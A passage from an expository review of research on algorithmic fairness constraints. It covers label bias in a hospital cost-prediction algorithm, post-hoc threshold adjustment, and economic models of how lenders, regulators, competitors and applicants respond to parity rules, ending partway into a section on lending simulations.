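A commercial algorithm provides better evidence that wrong labels cause harm, because researchers could compare the recorded outcome with a more suitable one. American hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

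The algorithm did not use race, and it accurately predicted its label, the cost of a patient's care over the next year, for both Black and white patients. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and to how doctors treat Black patients. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

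Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem by simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict.

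They then trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted, and none used race or an equality constraint.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
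| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost nearly doubled the Black share of those selected. The patients selected this way also accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures show whom the algorithm would select, not whether anyone's health improved.

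An equality constraint on the original algorithm could have made matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's records but 17.7% of the patients automatically identified, so they already had the higher selection rate. By that measure White patients were the disadvantaged group, even though the hospital underestimated Black patients' needs. Demographic parity would have taken away about a third of Black patients' places. Equal opportunity would have done little for sick patients with low costs, because they don't count as qualified when cost is the label.

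Another remedy is to keep the label but remove some inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same data to compare two models that predicted cost. One had 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending improves predictions of future spending, but it also favours patients who already find it easy to get care.

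### How much accuracy a constraint has to cost

Even with correct labels, a developer can lose accuracy by enforcing a constraint badly. Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting thresholds after training inspired hundreds of papers proposing more sophisticated methods. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether these were better. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly large American census surveys, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance coverage. For each task they combined standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods and tried 50 settings of each combination. The constraint was equalised odds, applied across four racial groups in the main tests.

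They argue that two mistakes had made earlier comparisons unfair to the threshold method. Researchers usually required it to achieve exact equality while letting rival methods leave a small gap, which is easier. The rivals also often started from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first mistake by calculating the best thresholds for any chosen tolerance, and with the second by a step they call unprocessing:

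1. Take the scores from each trained model, including those trained under a constraint, and choose new thresholds for each group with accuracy as the only goal.
2. Pick the model that is now the most accurate.
3. Reset that model's thresholds to meet equalised odds at each tolerance, and compare the results with all the original models.

On every dataset, this single model with thresholds applied matched or beat every other model at every level of equality, within the margin of error. Methods that altered the data before training did poorly. One of the better methods that act during training took about ten times as long to run as the ordinary model. But in three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method helped by producing better scores, and that thresholds could then achieve the required equality.

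Allowing a small gap between groups can reduce the accuracy lost under equalised odds. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for coin flips and brought every group's decisions closer to their most accurate level.

These findings weaken studies that report harm after testing a clumsy method or using a poor dataset. Cruz and Hardt refused to use German Credit, one of the datasets on which Mittelstadt and colleagues ran their toolkit. It has only 1,000 records, dates from the 1970s, and researchers cannot accurately recover each person's sex from it. Comparing men and women on such data provides little evidence about fairness methods.

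Later work is divided, although the evidence leans towards thresholds. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic data generated under privacy protections, which distort the original patterns. Adjusting decisions after training remained reliable, while methods that act earlier were more fragile. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that building the constraint into training typically gives the best trade-off, but presents this as background, not as a test result. Cruz and Hardt explain that thresholds are close to optimal when the underlying scores are close to the best possible, which is plausible for tables of survey data. This suggests that the disagreement could matter for images or text, which they did not test. Their method also requires the decision maker to know each person's group and to be allowed to use it.

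### Public programmes with few places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost of equal opportunity in programmes that can help only a limited number of people. They worked with records from three government partners and one public dataset:

- A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
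- San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to check every apartment building for dangerous conditions each year.
- El Salvador's education ministry could support only some of the students likely to drop out, and the researchers modelled a list of 10,000.
- DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for American classrooms, supplied data for an imagined scheme to help 1,000 struggling funding requests.

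The researchers kept the number of places fixed and chose a threshold for each group so that the true positive rates matched. They set the thresholds on earlier records and tested them on later ones, as an agency would have to do. Before the adjustment, the gaps between groups were large in all four settings. In the Kansas data, the true positive rate for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal. Average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

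With the same number of places and almost the same precision, each programme would reach about as many people in need as before. The adjustment was not levelling down, because it moved places from the other group to the disadvantaged one. The researchers applied it to past data, so the results do not show what happened to people in practice.

The one failure they found came from a more elaborate method, which picked a separate best model for each group. Hispanic people made up only about 11% of the Kansas data, and with so few cases the method tended to pick a model that looked more precise than it was. It therefore reserved too few places for Hispanic people, and their true positive rate fell short of the target. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the group's share above 20%, the method performed as well as the simpler one.

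Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why equality sacrificed so little accuracy. When places are scarce, the cut-off is high and many people just above and below it are in real need, so a small shift in thresholds closes the gap. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group. They expect a larger loss of accuracy where either condition fails. In Hardt and colleagues' lending calculation, the lender had no fixed number of loans, and equal opportunity gave up about 7% of the greatest possible profit.

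### What better data and methods leave open

A developer has to know about label bias before correcting it, and the records may not reveal it. In the hiring example, the records show 50 qualified people out of 200 in the disadvantaged group and 400 out of 800 in the other. A biased manager could have produced those numbers, but so could accurate labels and a real difference between the groups. Equal opportunity leads to the same decisions either way, because the model is trained only on the records. Of the 100 people hired from the disadvantaged group, 80 are qualified if the manager was biased, but only 40 if the labels were right. When a wrong approval hurts the person approved, as when a borrower defaults on a loan, the same constraint could help the group in one case and harm it in the other.

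Zanger-Tishler and colleagues encountered this difficulty in records of 25,918 felony arrests. Arrests are a poor label for crime because police make more of them in some neighbourhoods than in others. Whether a model should include the neighbourhood depends on how often its residents actually offend, compared with people of the same age and arrest record elsewhere. No one observes that rate, so the researchers simulated a range of possibilities. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime in some simulations and worsened them in others. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a way to correct biased labels during training, but it too relies on the developer being able to model how the bias arose.

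Sometimes a modest amount of better data is enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits the health-cost case and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients could identify the least biased of the three outcomes. This was possible because the hospital had recorded its patients' illnesses as well as their costs, whereas an employer has no comparable record for the people it never hired.

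Accurate labels also do not settle whether equality is the right goal. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise researchers for assuming that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed, and the work on label bias supports that criticism. They also object to the assumption that strict mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness. Better engineering does not remove this second assumption. Cruz and Hardt state that their results have no bearing on whether anyone should equalise error rates.

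In the diabetes example from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, demographic parity led to worse care for both groups even though the calculation assumed accurate risk estimates and set the thresholds exactly. Cruz and Hardt's method would not resolve Mittelstadt and colleagues' complaint either, because it also selects the most accurate decisions that satisfy the constraint. Even the repair of the health-cost algorithm depended on a judgement about the programme's purpose. Predicting cost was reasonable for a hospital trying to save money, and was a mistake only on the view that extra care should go to the sickest patients.

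## The view that incentives and competition decide who is harmed

When Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, they expected it to push lenders towards better predictions, because a lender that predicted badly for one group would bear more of the cost itself. Later researchers built a model in which the same constraint leads the lender to invest less in prediction, sometimes so much less that every group is worse off.

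On this view, the harm depends on how regulators, firms, their rivals and applicants behave. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, and researchers have checked only a few of the models' assumptions against data.

### A regulator who equalises the wrong benefit

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, treat a fairness constraint as a regulator's guess about what a loan is worth to people. The regulator assumes that an approved applicant gains a benefit $u$ and requires the bank to give both groups the same average benefit:

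$$E[u \cdot c \mid A=0] = E[u \cdot c \mid A=1],$$

where $c$ is the applicant's probability of approval. If the regulator assumes that everyone gains equally from a loan, this is demographic parity. It becomes equal opportunity if only people who would repay gain anything, and the regulator scales the gains so that the highest possible average is one in each group. The bank then chooses the most profitable rule that satisfies the constraint. The trouble is that the real benefit, $v$, depends on people's private circumstances, so the regulator can't observe it.

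The paper's example has two groups of equal size, each split evenly among three types of borrower. Suppose each group has 84 people, 28 of each type.

| Type of borrower | Chance of repaying, group 0 | Chance of repaying, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 100% |
| Second | 75% | 0% |
| Third | 25% | 0% |

A default costs the bank twice what a repaid loan earns, so it lends only to people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. It approves 56 people in group 0 and 28 in group 1. If everyone who gets a loan benefits equally, group 1 is the disadvantaged group.

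The regulator then imposes equal opportunity. The bank already approves all 28 people in group 1 who would repay, but only 42 of the 49 in group 0, so group 0 is behind by this measure. The bank could raise group 0's rate by lending to the third type, but the 7 repaid loans and 21 defaults would cost it 35 times the profit on a good loan. It instead refuses 4 of the 28 good borrowers in group 1, which costs only 4 times that profit. Both true positive rates are now 86%. Group 1 has lost four loans that its members would have repaid, with no gain for group 0.

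Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint cannot harm the disadvantaged group if the assumed benefit and the real one agree on which group is disadvantaged under the unconstrained rule, even if they differ in other ways. The maximum profit the bank can make from a group is highest at the level of benefit the bank would choose without the constraint, and falls on either side. The most profitable shared level must therefore lie between the two groups' peaks, so the group that was behind moves up or stays where it was. Everyone in that group who would have received a loan without the constraint still receives one.

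A regulator can also allow for error in the benefit it assumes. If that assumption is never wrong by more than a factor of $\alpha$ for anyone, the two measures must agree whenever one group's assumed benefit is more than $\alpha^2$ times the other's. With errors of up to 50% ($\alpha = 1.5$), for instance, a ratio above 2.25 is enough.

A fairness constraint can avoid harming the disadvantaged group without helping it. If the regulator in the worked case had imposed demographic parity, it would have identified the right group. But everyone in group 1 still without a loan is certain to default, so the bank would cut approvals in group 0 from 56 to 28 and leave group 1 at 28.

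The guarantee also doesn't cover unawareness. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in which a feature is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. A bank that can't see applicants' groups learns nothing from the feature, finds every applicant too risky and stops lending.

The paper contains no data on how often regulators misjudge which group is disadvantaged. Its proof also assumes that a loan benefits each type of borrower on average. That assumption does not hold in the one-step lending model of Liu and colleagues, where a likely defaulter can be better off without the loan. The proof further assumes that the bank knows each type's exact chance of repaying, whatever constraint the regulator imposes.

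### A lender that chooses how much to learn

In practice lenders pay for their predictions. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, let the lender decide how much to spend, and the protection that Ben-Porat and colleagues proved disappears. Their model works as follows:

1. The lender chooses an amount of effort, $s$, to put into data and modelling. Each further improvement costs more than the last.
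2. Effort separates the scores of good applicants from those of bad ones. Good applicants' scores spread uniformly between $\gamma s$ and 1, and bad applicants' scores spread uniformly between 0 and $1-\gamma s$. With no effort, the two ranges are identical.
3. The rate of learning, $\gamma$, is lower for the protected group ($\gamma_p$) than for the regular group ($\gamma_r$), so the same effort separates its members less well.
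4. The lender sets its thresholds to earn the most profit that the law allows.

Fu and colleagues compare two laws. One requires the same threshold for both groups, which is how they read current American law, and the other requires equal opportunity. They assume that the groups are the same size, that the lender has no prejudice, and that approving everyone in either group would lose money.

Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default, with $\gamma_r = 1$ and $\gamma_p = 0.8$. Suppose also that the cost of effort leads a lender with one threshold to choose $s = 0.36$. The lender sets the threshold at 0.64, and everyone in the regular group who scores above it would repay. In the protected group, half of those who would repay score above 0.64, but so do a tenth of those who would default. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example.

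| Rule | Effort | Good applicants approved, protected group | Bad applicants approved, protected group | Good applicants approved, regular group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.36 | 50 | 10 | 56 |
| Equal opportunity, if effort stayed the same | 0.36 | 56 | 16 | 56 |
| Equal opportunity, a default costs 1.05 times the profit on a good loan | 0.34 | 52 | 14 | 52 |
| Equal opportunity, a default costs 1.5 times that profit | 0.23 | 30 | 7 | 30 |

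The second row shows the predicted result if the model's accuracy is held fixed. The protected group's threshold falls and six more of its good applicants get loans. In the last two rows, the lender also adjusts its spending. When defaults cost little, it cuts effort slightly and the protected group keeps part of its gain. When defaults cost more, it cuts effort by a third, becomes more cautious with both groups, and approves 20 fewer good applicants in the protected group than it did with one threshold. The group also has three fewer defaults, but that makes up for little of the loss. The regular group loses 26 good loans, and the lender makes less profit.

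Effort falls because the constraint takes away part of the return on it. Let $\alpha_p$ be what the lender would earn from approving every good applicant in the protected group, and $\beta_p$ what it would lose from approving every bad one. Subtracting the lender's revenue under equal opportunity from its revenue with one threshold gives

$$(\beta_p-\alpha_p)\,\gamma_r s\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma_r s}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma_p s}\right].$$

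This penalty grows with $s$ because more effort improves predictions faster for the regular group, so the lender can safely approve more of that group's good applicants. Equal opportunity then requires the lender to match that rate in the protected group, where its predictions are less accurate and it must accept more defaults. Fu and colleagues compare the effect to a tax on learning. They prove that the protected group's true positive rate falls once $\beta_p$ is large enough relative to $\alpha_p$. In the example, this happens when a default costs more than about 1.07 times the profit on a good loan. Precision in the protected group is always lower than with one threshold.

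The formula also helps explain the disagreement with Hardt and colleagues. The penalty falls to zero as $\gamma_p$ approaches $\gamma_r$, so under equal opportunity a lender that could pay for better data about the protected group alone would have a reason to do so, much as Hardt and colleagues hoped. The lender in the model cannot do this, because one level of effort applies to both groups and the two learning rates are fixed. The prediction of lower investment depends heavily on this restriction. Fu and colleagues conclude that policy should aim to narrow the gap in learning rates.

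Using one threshold for everyone is also a constraint, so these comparisons do not measure relative harm as Liu and colleagues define it. A lender bound by neither a single threshold nor equal opportunity would approve only applicants it was sure would repay. In the example, it would approve 42 good applicants from the protected group in the cheaper market and 63 in the more expensive one, with no defaults in either. Compared with that baseline, equal opportunity adds about 10 good loans and 14 defaults in the cheaper market. In the more expensive market, it removes 33 good loans and adds 7 defaults, so the harm there is larger than when equal opportunity is compared with a single threshold.

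Fu and colleagues used data to check one assumption, that predictions are worse for the protected group. On 3,776 loan applications to Prosper, an online lending platform, their best algorithm was 73% accurate for men and 65% for women. They found a smaller gap in the German Credit dataset, where the information on sex is unreliable. An accuracy gap at one moment is only indirect evidence of how quickly accuracy improves with spending.

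They varied other assumptions only in theory. The constraint still reduced effort when the groups defaulted at equal rates or differed in size, when current loans improved later predictions, and when many identical lenders competed. They did not test the uniform scores or the cost of effort on real lenders, and they did not observe any firm cutting its spending on prediction after a parity rule took effect.

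### Fair lenders in an unfair market

Borrowers can usually apply to more than one lender. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) show in *Fairness under Competition* that even when every lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly, good borrowers in one group can be less likely than those in another to get at least one offer.

Suppose two lenders each reject 20% of good borrowers in both groups. For the first group, each lender has trained its own model on its own data, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both lenders reject only 4% of good borrowers, so 96% get at least one offer. Neither lender has enough data on the second group, so both buy the same model from another company. Both lenders then wrongly reject the same people, and only 80% of good borrowers get an offer.

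In general, for two lenders that satisfy equal opportunity, the gap between the groups is

$$\sigma_1\sigma_2\,|\rho^0-\rho^1|,$$

where $\rho^0$ and $\rho^1$ are the correlations between the lenders' decisions about good borrowers in each group. If lender $\ell$ wrongly rejects a share $m_\ell$ of good borrowers, then $\sigma_\ell=\sqrt{m_\ell(1-m_\ell)}$. In the example the gap is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1$, or 16 percentage points. It shrinks as the lenders become more accurate.

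The same gap can arise if the lenders do not reach the same people. If both lenders serve everyone in the first group but each person in the second group can apply to only one, a good borrower in the second group who is wrongly rejected cannot try the other lender.

How much this matters depends on what a second offer is worth. Shared mistakes leave more people with no offer, but also more people with two. In the example, good borrowers in each group receive 1.6 offers on average. If a second offer were worth as much as the first, for example because borrowers wanted both loans, the groups would be equally well off. Gradwohl and colleagues mostly assume that one offer is enough, which is reasonable for someone who needs a single mortgage.

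Making each lender fair can make the market less fair. In one example, the first lender serves both groups, and it never rejects a good borrower in group 0 but sometimes does in group 1. The second lender serves only group 1 and makes no mistakes, so every good borrower in the market gets an offer. If the first lender complies with equal opportunity by rejecting good borrowers in group 0 as often as in group 1, some good borrowers in group 0 get no offer. Group 1 gains nothing, because the second lender already made offers to the good borrowers the first one rejected. The first lender had treated group 0 better, so the example shows levelling down rather than harm to the disadvantaged group.

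They tested how common the problem is on about 890,000 loans made through Lending Club, another online platform, between 2007 and 2015. The data do not record race or sex, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. They trained simple models for two imaginary lenders, adjusted each with the Fairlearn toolkit, and measured the gap between the two groups in the market before and after. When both lenders served everybody, the adjustment widened the gap in about three-quarters or more of the runs with 300 training examples, and in 16% to 30% of the runs with 100,000. In a version where one lender served only people with mortgages, the effect disappeared with the largest training sets.

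These figures show how often the gap grew, but the growth could be tiny. In one highlighted run, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. A wider gap doesn't show that either group received fewer offers, and mortgage status is a weak substitute for race or sex. The experiment supports the claim that fairness at each firm doesn't guarantee fairness across the market, but it provides little evidence of harm to a protected group.

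### Applicants who respond to a lower standard

Constraints may also change how applicants behave. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, studied demographic parity, here a rule that requires employers to promote two groups at the same rate. In their model, workers in both groups are equally able, but they must decide whether to invest in the skills that a better job requires. Employers see only an imperfect test of those skills.

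In their simplest example, the test result can be pass, unclear or fail. A skilled worker passes 70% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result, while an unskilled worker fails 80% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the cost of becoming skilled is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1. The employer loses 1.5 times as much by promoting an unskilled worker as it gains by promoting a skilled one, so it pays to promote people with unclear results only if at least half of their group is skilled.

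If workers in group W expect employers to accept unclear results, becoming skilled raises their chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. With a promotion worth 0.7, that gain is worth $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so the 56% of workers whose costs are below 0.56 acquire the skills. That is enough to justify accepting unclear results. If workers in group B expect employers to reject unclear results, becoming skilled raises their chance only from zero to 70%. That gain is worth 0.49, so 49% acquire the skills, which is too few to justify accepting unclear results. The stereotype about group B becomes true because workers respond to it, even though the two groups started out identical.

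Now the government requires equal promotion rates. If group B is a small share of the workforce (here, less than about 9%), employers lose least by promoting more of its members and keeping their standard for group W unchanged. They promote every group B worker with an unclear result and some who fail. But a worker who may be promoted after failing has less reason to learn. The process settles when employers promote 21% of the group B workers who fail. An unskilled worker in group B then has a 37% chance of promotion, so becoming skilled is worth only $0.63 \times 0.7 = 0.44$.

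| Group | Share who are skilled | Share promoted | Share of those promoted who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, with or without the rule | 56% | 65% | 86% |
| B, without the rule | 49% | 34% | 100% |
| B, with the rule | 44% | 65% | 68% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Whether it harms group B depends on what counts as harm. Nearly twice as many of its members get the better job, which every worker in the model wants, skilled or not. But the group is less skilled than before, and employers correctly think less of it. If the government withdrew the rule, employers would go back to rejecting unclear results and the job gains would vanish.

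The same rule can also eliminate the stereotype, as its supporters hope. Coate and Loury show that it will do so if the test reveals little about skill, or if the average worker would find the skills a poor investment even with the strongest incentive. But the stereotype may disappear because employers lower their opinion of group W to match their opinion of the other group, which leaves both groups worse off. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than pressing employers to promote them.

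A group-blind rule may not solve the problem either. *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* presents a model in which stereotypes come from social inequality and can persist under group-blind admissions. When they do persist, eliminating them would require holding disadvantaged students to a higher standard, which few people would call fair.

Unlike most of these models, Coate and Loury's has been tested with human participants. In *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) had 90 Australian students play workers in group B, while a computer played the employers and group W. The students decided repeatedly whether to pay for skills before, during and after a quota. Each student faced one of three settings, for which the theory predicts different effects.

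| Predicted effect of the quota | Before (predicted / observed) | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminates the stereotype | 10% / 45% | 40% / 51% | 40% / 48% |
| Raises investment while it lasts | 10% / 41% | 20% / 36% | 10% / 31% |
| Lowers investment while it lasts | 40% / 59% | 20% / 46% | 40% / 48% |

The students invested more than the theory predicted throughout. Investment also tended to drift down as the experiment went on, whatever the policy. After allowing for this trend, Feltovich and colleagues found that the quota raised investment in the first two settings, as predicted. It had no significant effect in the third, where the theory predicted harm and investment fell by 13 points before the adjustment. Removing the quota did raise investment there, which fits the theory. The experiment tested only how workers respond to incentives. It could not test whether real employers'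 beliefs adjust as the model requires, and the instructions described an "investment game" without mentioning discrimination.

People may also learn what is worth doing by watching others succeed. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) simulates this with records of Portuguese secondary-school students and an algorithm that predicts their grades. Each simulated student looks for a role model with a better predicted grade and copies that person's changeable characteristics if the gain outweighs the effort. A characteristic counts as harder to acquire the rarer it is within the student's own group. For example, if few girls have reached a given level of qualification, reaching it counts as harder for a girl.

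A fairness constraint then gives some girls a better prediction without their changing anything, which has two opposing effects. These girls have less reason to improve, but they can also become role models whom other girls feel able to imitate. In the simulation, a weak constraint reduced clustering, the tendency of girls to have qualifications similar to one another's and different from boys'. A strong constraint could leave girls more clustered than at the start. A second measure of segregation, how evenly girls and boys mix across types of qualification, barely changed however strong the constraint was.

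More clustering is not necessarily harmful, since groups may specialise in different things. Heidari and colleagues use real student records but simulate the imitation, and they leave it to future experiments to test whether people choose role models this way.

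## Lending studies that test whether more approvals help borrowers

Liu and colleagues built the harm of default into their model of lending, whereas much of the theory about lenders' incentives treats a loan as a benefit to whoever gets it. Later researchers extended the model to trained classifiers and longer periods. The main studies all use real American credit scores from 2003 but simulate how a loan affects the borrower.

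### When a loan helps the borrower

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with a chance $p$ of repaying can then expect a change of

$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two-thirds. Suppose a constraint leads a bank to approve 100 extra people who repay 60% of the time. The 60 who repay gain 4,500 points between them and the 40 who default lose 6,000, an average loss of 15 points each. If the extra borrowers repaid 80% of the time, they would gain 30 points each on average.

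The bank also has a break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it needs a repayment chance of at least 80%, and if a default costs ten times as much, it needs 91%. A bank that only wants profit will therefore refuse everyone a loan would be expected to hurt, as well as some people one would help.

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the borrower's, because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when one repays. Under this assumption, they prove that the profit-maximising rule never causes active harm to the group on average, though some approved borrowers will still default and lose 150 points. A fairness constraint could still help the group by extending loans to people between the two break-even points.

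### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that the bank approves, and call this the outcome curve. It starts at zero, because no scores change without loans, and rises while each new borrower has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. It then falls, and may drop below zero. The curve has only one peak because the bank approves the safest applicants first.

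Suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 applicants in five bands of 20, whose chances of repaying are 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

| Share of the group approved | Repayment chance of the last 20 approved | Average change for those 20 | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −0.75 |
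| 100% | 20% | −105 | −21.75 |

A bank that needs an 80% repayment chance approves only the first 20 people. Approving 40 would help the group most. At 60 approvals, the last 20 borrowers can expect to lose points, but the group's average is still slightly better than under the unconstrained rule. Relative harm begins at about 61 approvals and active harm at about 79.

### How a constraint can lead to too much lending

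Suppose the advantaged group also falls into five equal bands, with repayment chances of 98%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 50%. Without a fairness constraint, the bank would approve 80% of this group. Under demographic parity, the most profitable shared approval rate depends on how large each group is.

| Disadvantaged group's share of all applicants | Shared approval rate | Average change in the disadvantaged group's scores |
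|---|---|---|
| More than 75% | 20% | +10.5 (as with no constraint) |
| 33% to 75% | 40% | +14.25 |
| 11% to 33% | 60% | +11.25 |
| Less than 11% | 80% | −0.75 |

In the step from 60% to 80%, each extra borrower in the advantaged group earns the bank a quarter of the profit on a repaid loan, while each extra borrower in the disadvantaged group loses it twice the profit on a repaid loan. The step is therefore profitable if the advantaged group is more than eight times as large as the disadvantaged group. The people and the constraint are the same in every row, but the result for the disadvantaged group ranges from the best possible outcome to harm.

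Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, demographic parity causes active harm to a small enough disadvantaged group if lending to that group at the rate that suits the advantaged group would lower its scores. Small minorities are most at risk because the bank loses little by lending too freely to them.

Equal opportunity can lead to too much lending for the same reason, though often to a lesser degree. If the disadvantaged group makes up 5% of applicants in the example, the bank still approves 80% of the advantaged group, including 88% of those who would repay. To match that true positive rate, the bank must approve 73% of the disadvantaged group, which lowers that group's average gain to 3.5 points. This is relative harm, whereas demographic parity would cause active harm.

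Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity is safer in this way when the two groups' score distributions differ only in that the disadvantaged group's is shifted downwards, and when lending to everyone in that group who scores above its average would raise the group's scores overall. They also find settings in which equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and demographic parity helps it, so neither constraint is safer in general.

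### How equal opportunity can lead to too little lending

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens when the group has a lower selection rate but a higher true positive rate, which is possible if its members differ widely in their chances of repaying.

Suppose 40 of the group's 100 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 60 have a 5% chance. The bank approves the 40, who include 38 of the 41 people who would repay, for a true positive rate of 93%. In an advantaged group of the same size, 60 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and 40 have a 70% chance. The bank approves the 60, who include 54 of the 82 people who would repay, for a true positive rate of 66%.

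The bank could comply by lending to about 31 more people in the advantaged group, at an expected cost of about 16 times the profit on a good loan. Refusing about 12 of the safest applicants in the disadvantaged group is cheaper, at about 9 times that profit, but it lowers that group's average gain from 25.5 points to 18.1. The regulator in Ben-Porat and colleagues' paper, who misjudged which group was behind, caused the same kind of loss.

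Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity never leads the bank to approve fewer people in the group that had the lower selection rate.

### The 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the 2003 credit scores, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. They estimated the chance of repayment at each score from records of who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They did this separately for each group because Black and white people with the same score had different chances of repaying.

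When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend so much to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity had similar effects on Black borrowers' scores, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three rules lowered the average.

The two break-even points help to explain the difference. Borrowers can expect to gain from a loan if their chance of repaying it is above 67%. The bank refuses anyone below 80% at a ratio of four, and anyone below 91% at a ratio of ten. A more cautious bank therefore refuses more borrowers who could expect to gain, and it also chooses a lower shared approval rate under demographic parity. For the same borrowers, whether the constraint caused active harm depended on the bank's costs.

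### When the bank underestimates a group

All of this assumes the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues prove that if the bank systematically underestimates this chance for the disadvantaged group, it lends the group too little, with or without demographic parity. Demographic parity is then less likely to harm the group and can help it in more cases.

Suppose the bank estimates the disadvantaged group's repayment chances as the five in the outcome-curve table, but the true chances are 95%, 90%, 75%, 60% and 40%. With no constraint, the bank still approves 20% of the group, and the group's average gain is 12.75 points. If demographic parity raises the approval rate to 80%, the average gain rises to 24 points, although the same rate caused active harm when the bank's estimates were right.

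As with biased labels, someone has to know that the estimates are too low before relying on the constraint to correct them.

### Targeting the borrowers' outcomes directly

A regulator could also enforce a constraint less strictly. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank pays a penalty for a gap between groups, instead of having to close it completely, its approval rates fall between the unconstrained and fully constrained rates. In the example, a suitable penalty could keep the approval rate near 40% instead of raising it to 80%, but choosing that penalty would require knowing the outcome curve.

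With that knowledge, the bank wouldn't need an equality constraint. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could raise the disadvantaged group's scores as much as possible while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. The best policy is to lower the group's threshold until the curve peaks or the bank reaches that profit limit. For the 100 applicants in the example, moving from 20 approvals to 40 would cost the bank only five times the profit on a single good loan.

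Later methods build outcomes into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes an algorithm that lets the user cap the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes that groups should make equal average gains in qualification over time. This rule uses the right measure but doesn't require any improvement, because it is also satisfied when no group gains anything.

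### Training models under five constraints

Liu and colleagues set thresholds on a known score. In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) tested whether borrowers also lose when developers train standard machine-learning models under a fairness constraint. They used the 2003 data to generate 100,000 applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white. Of the Black applicants, 34% would repay. The models' only inputs were race and credit score.

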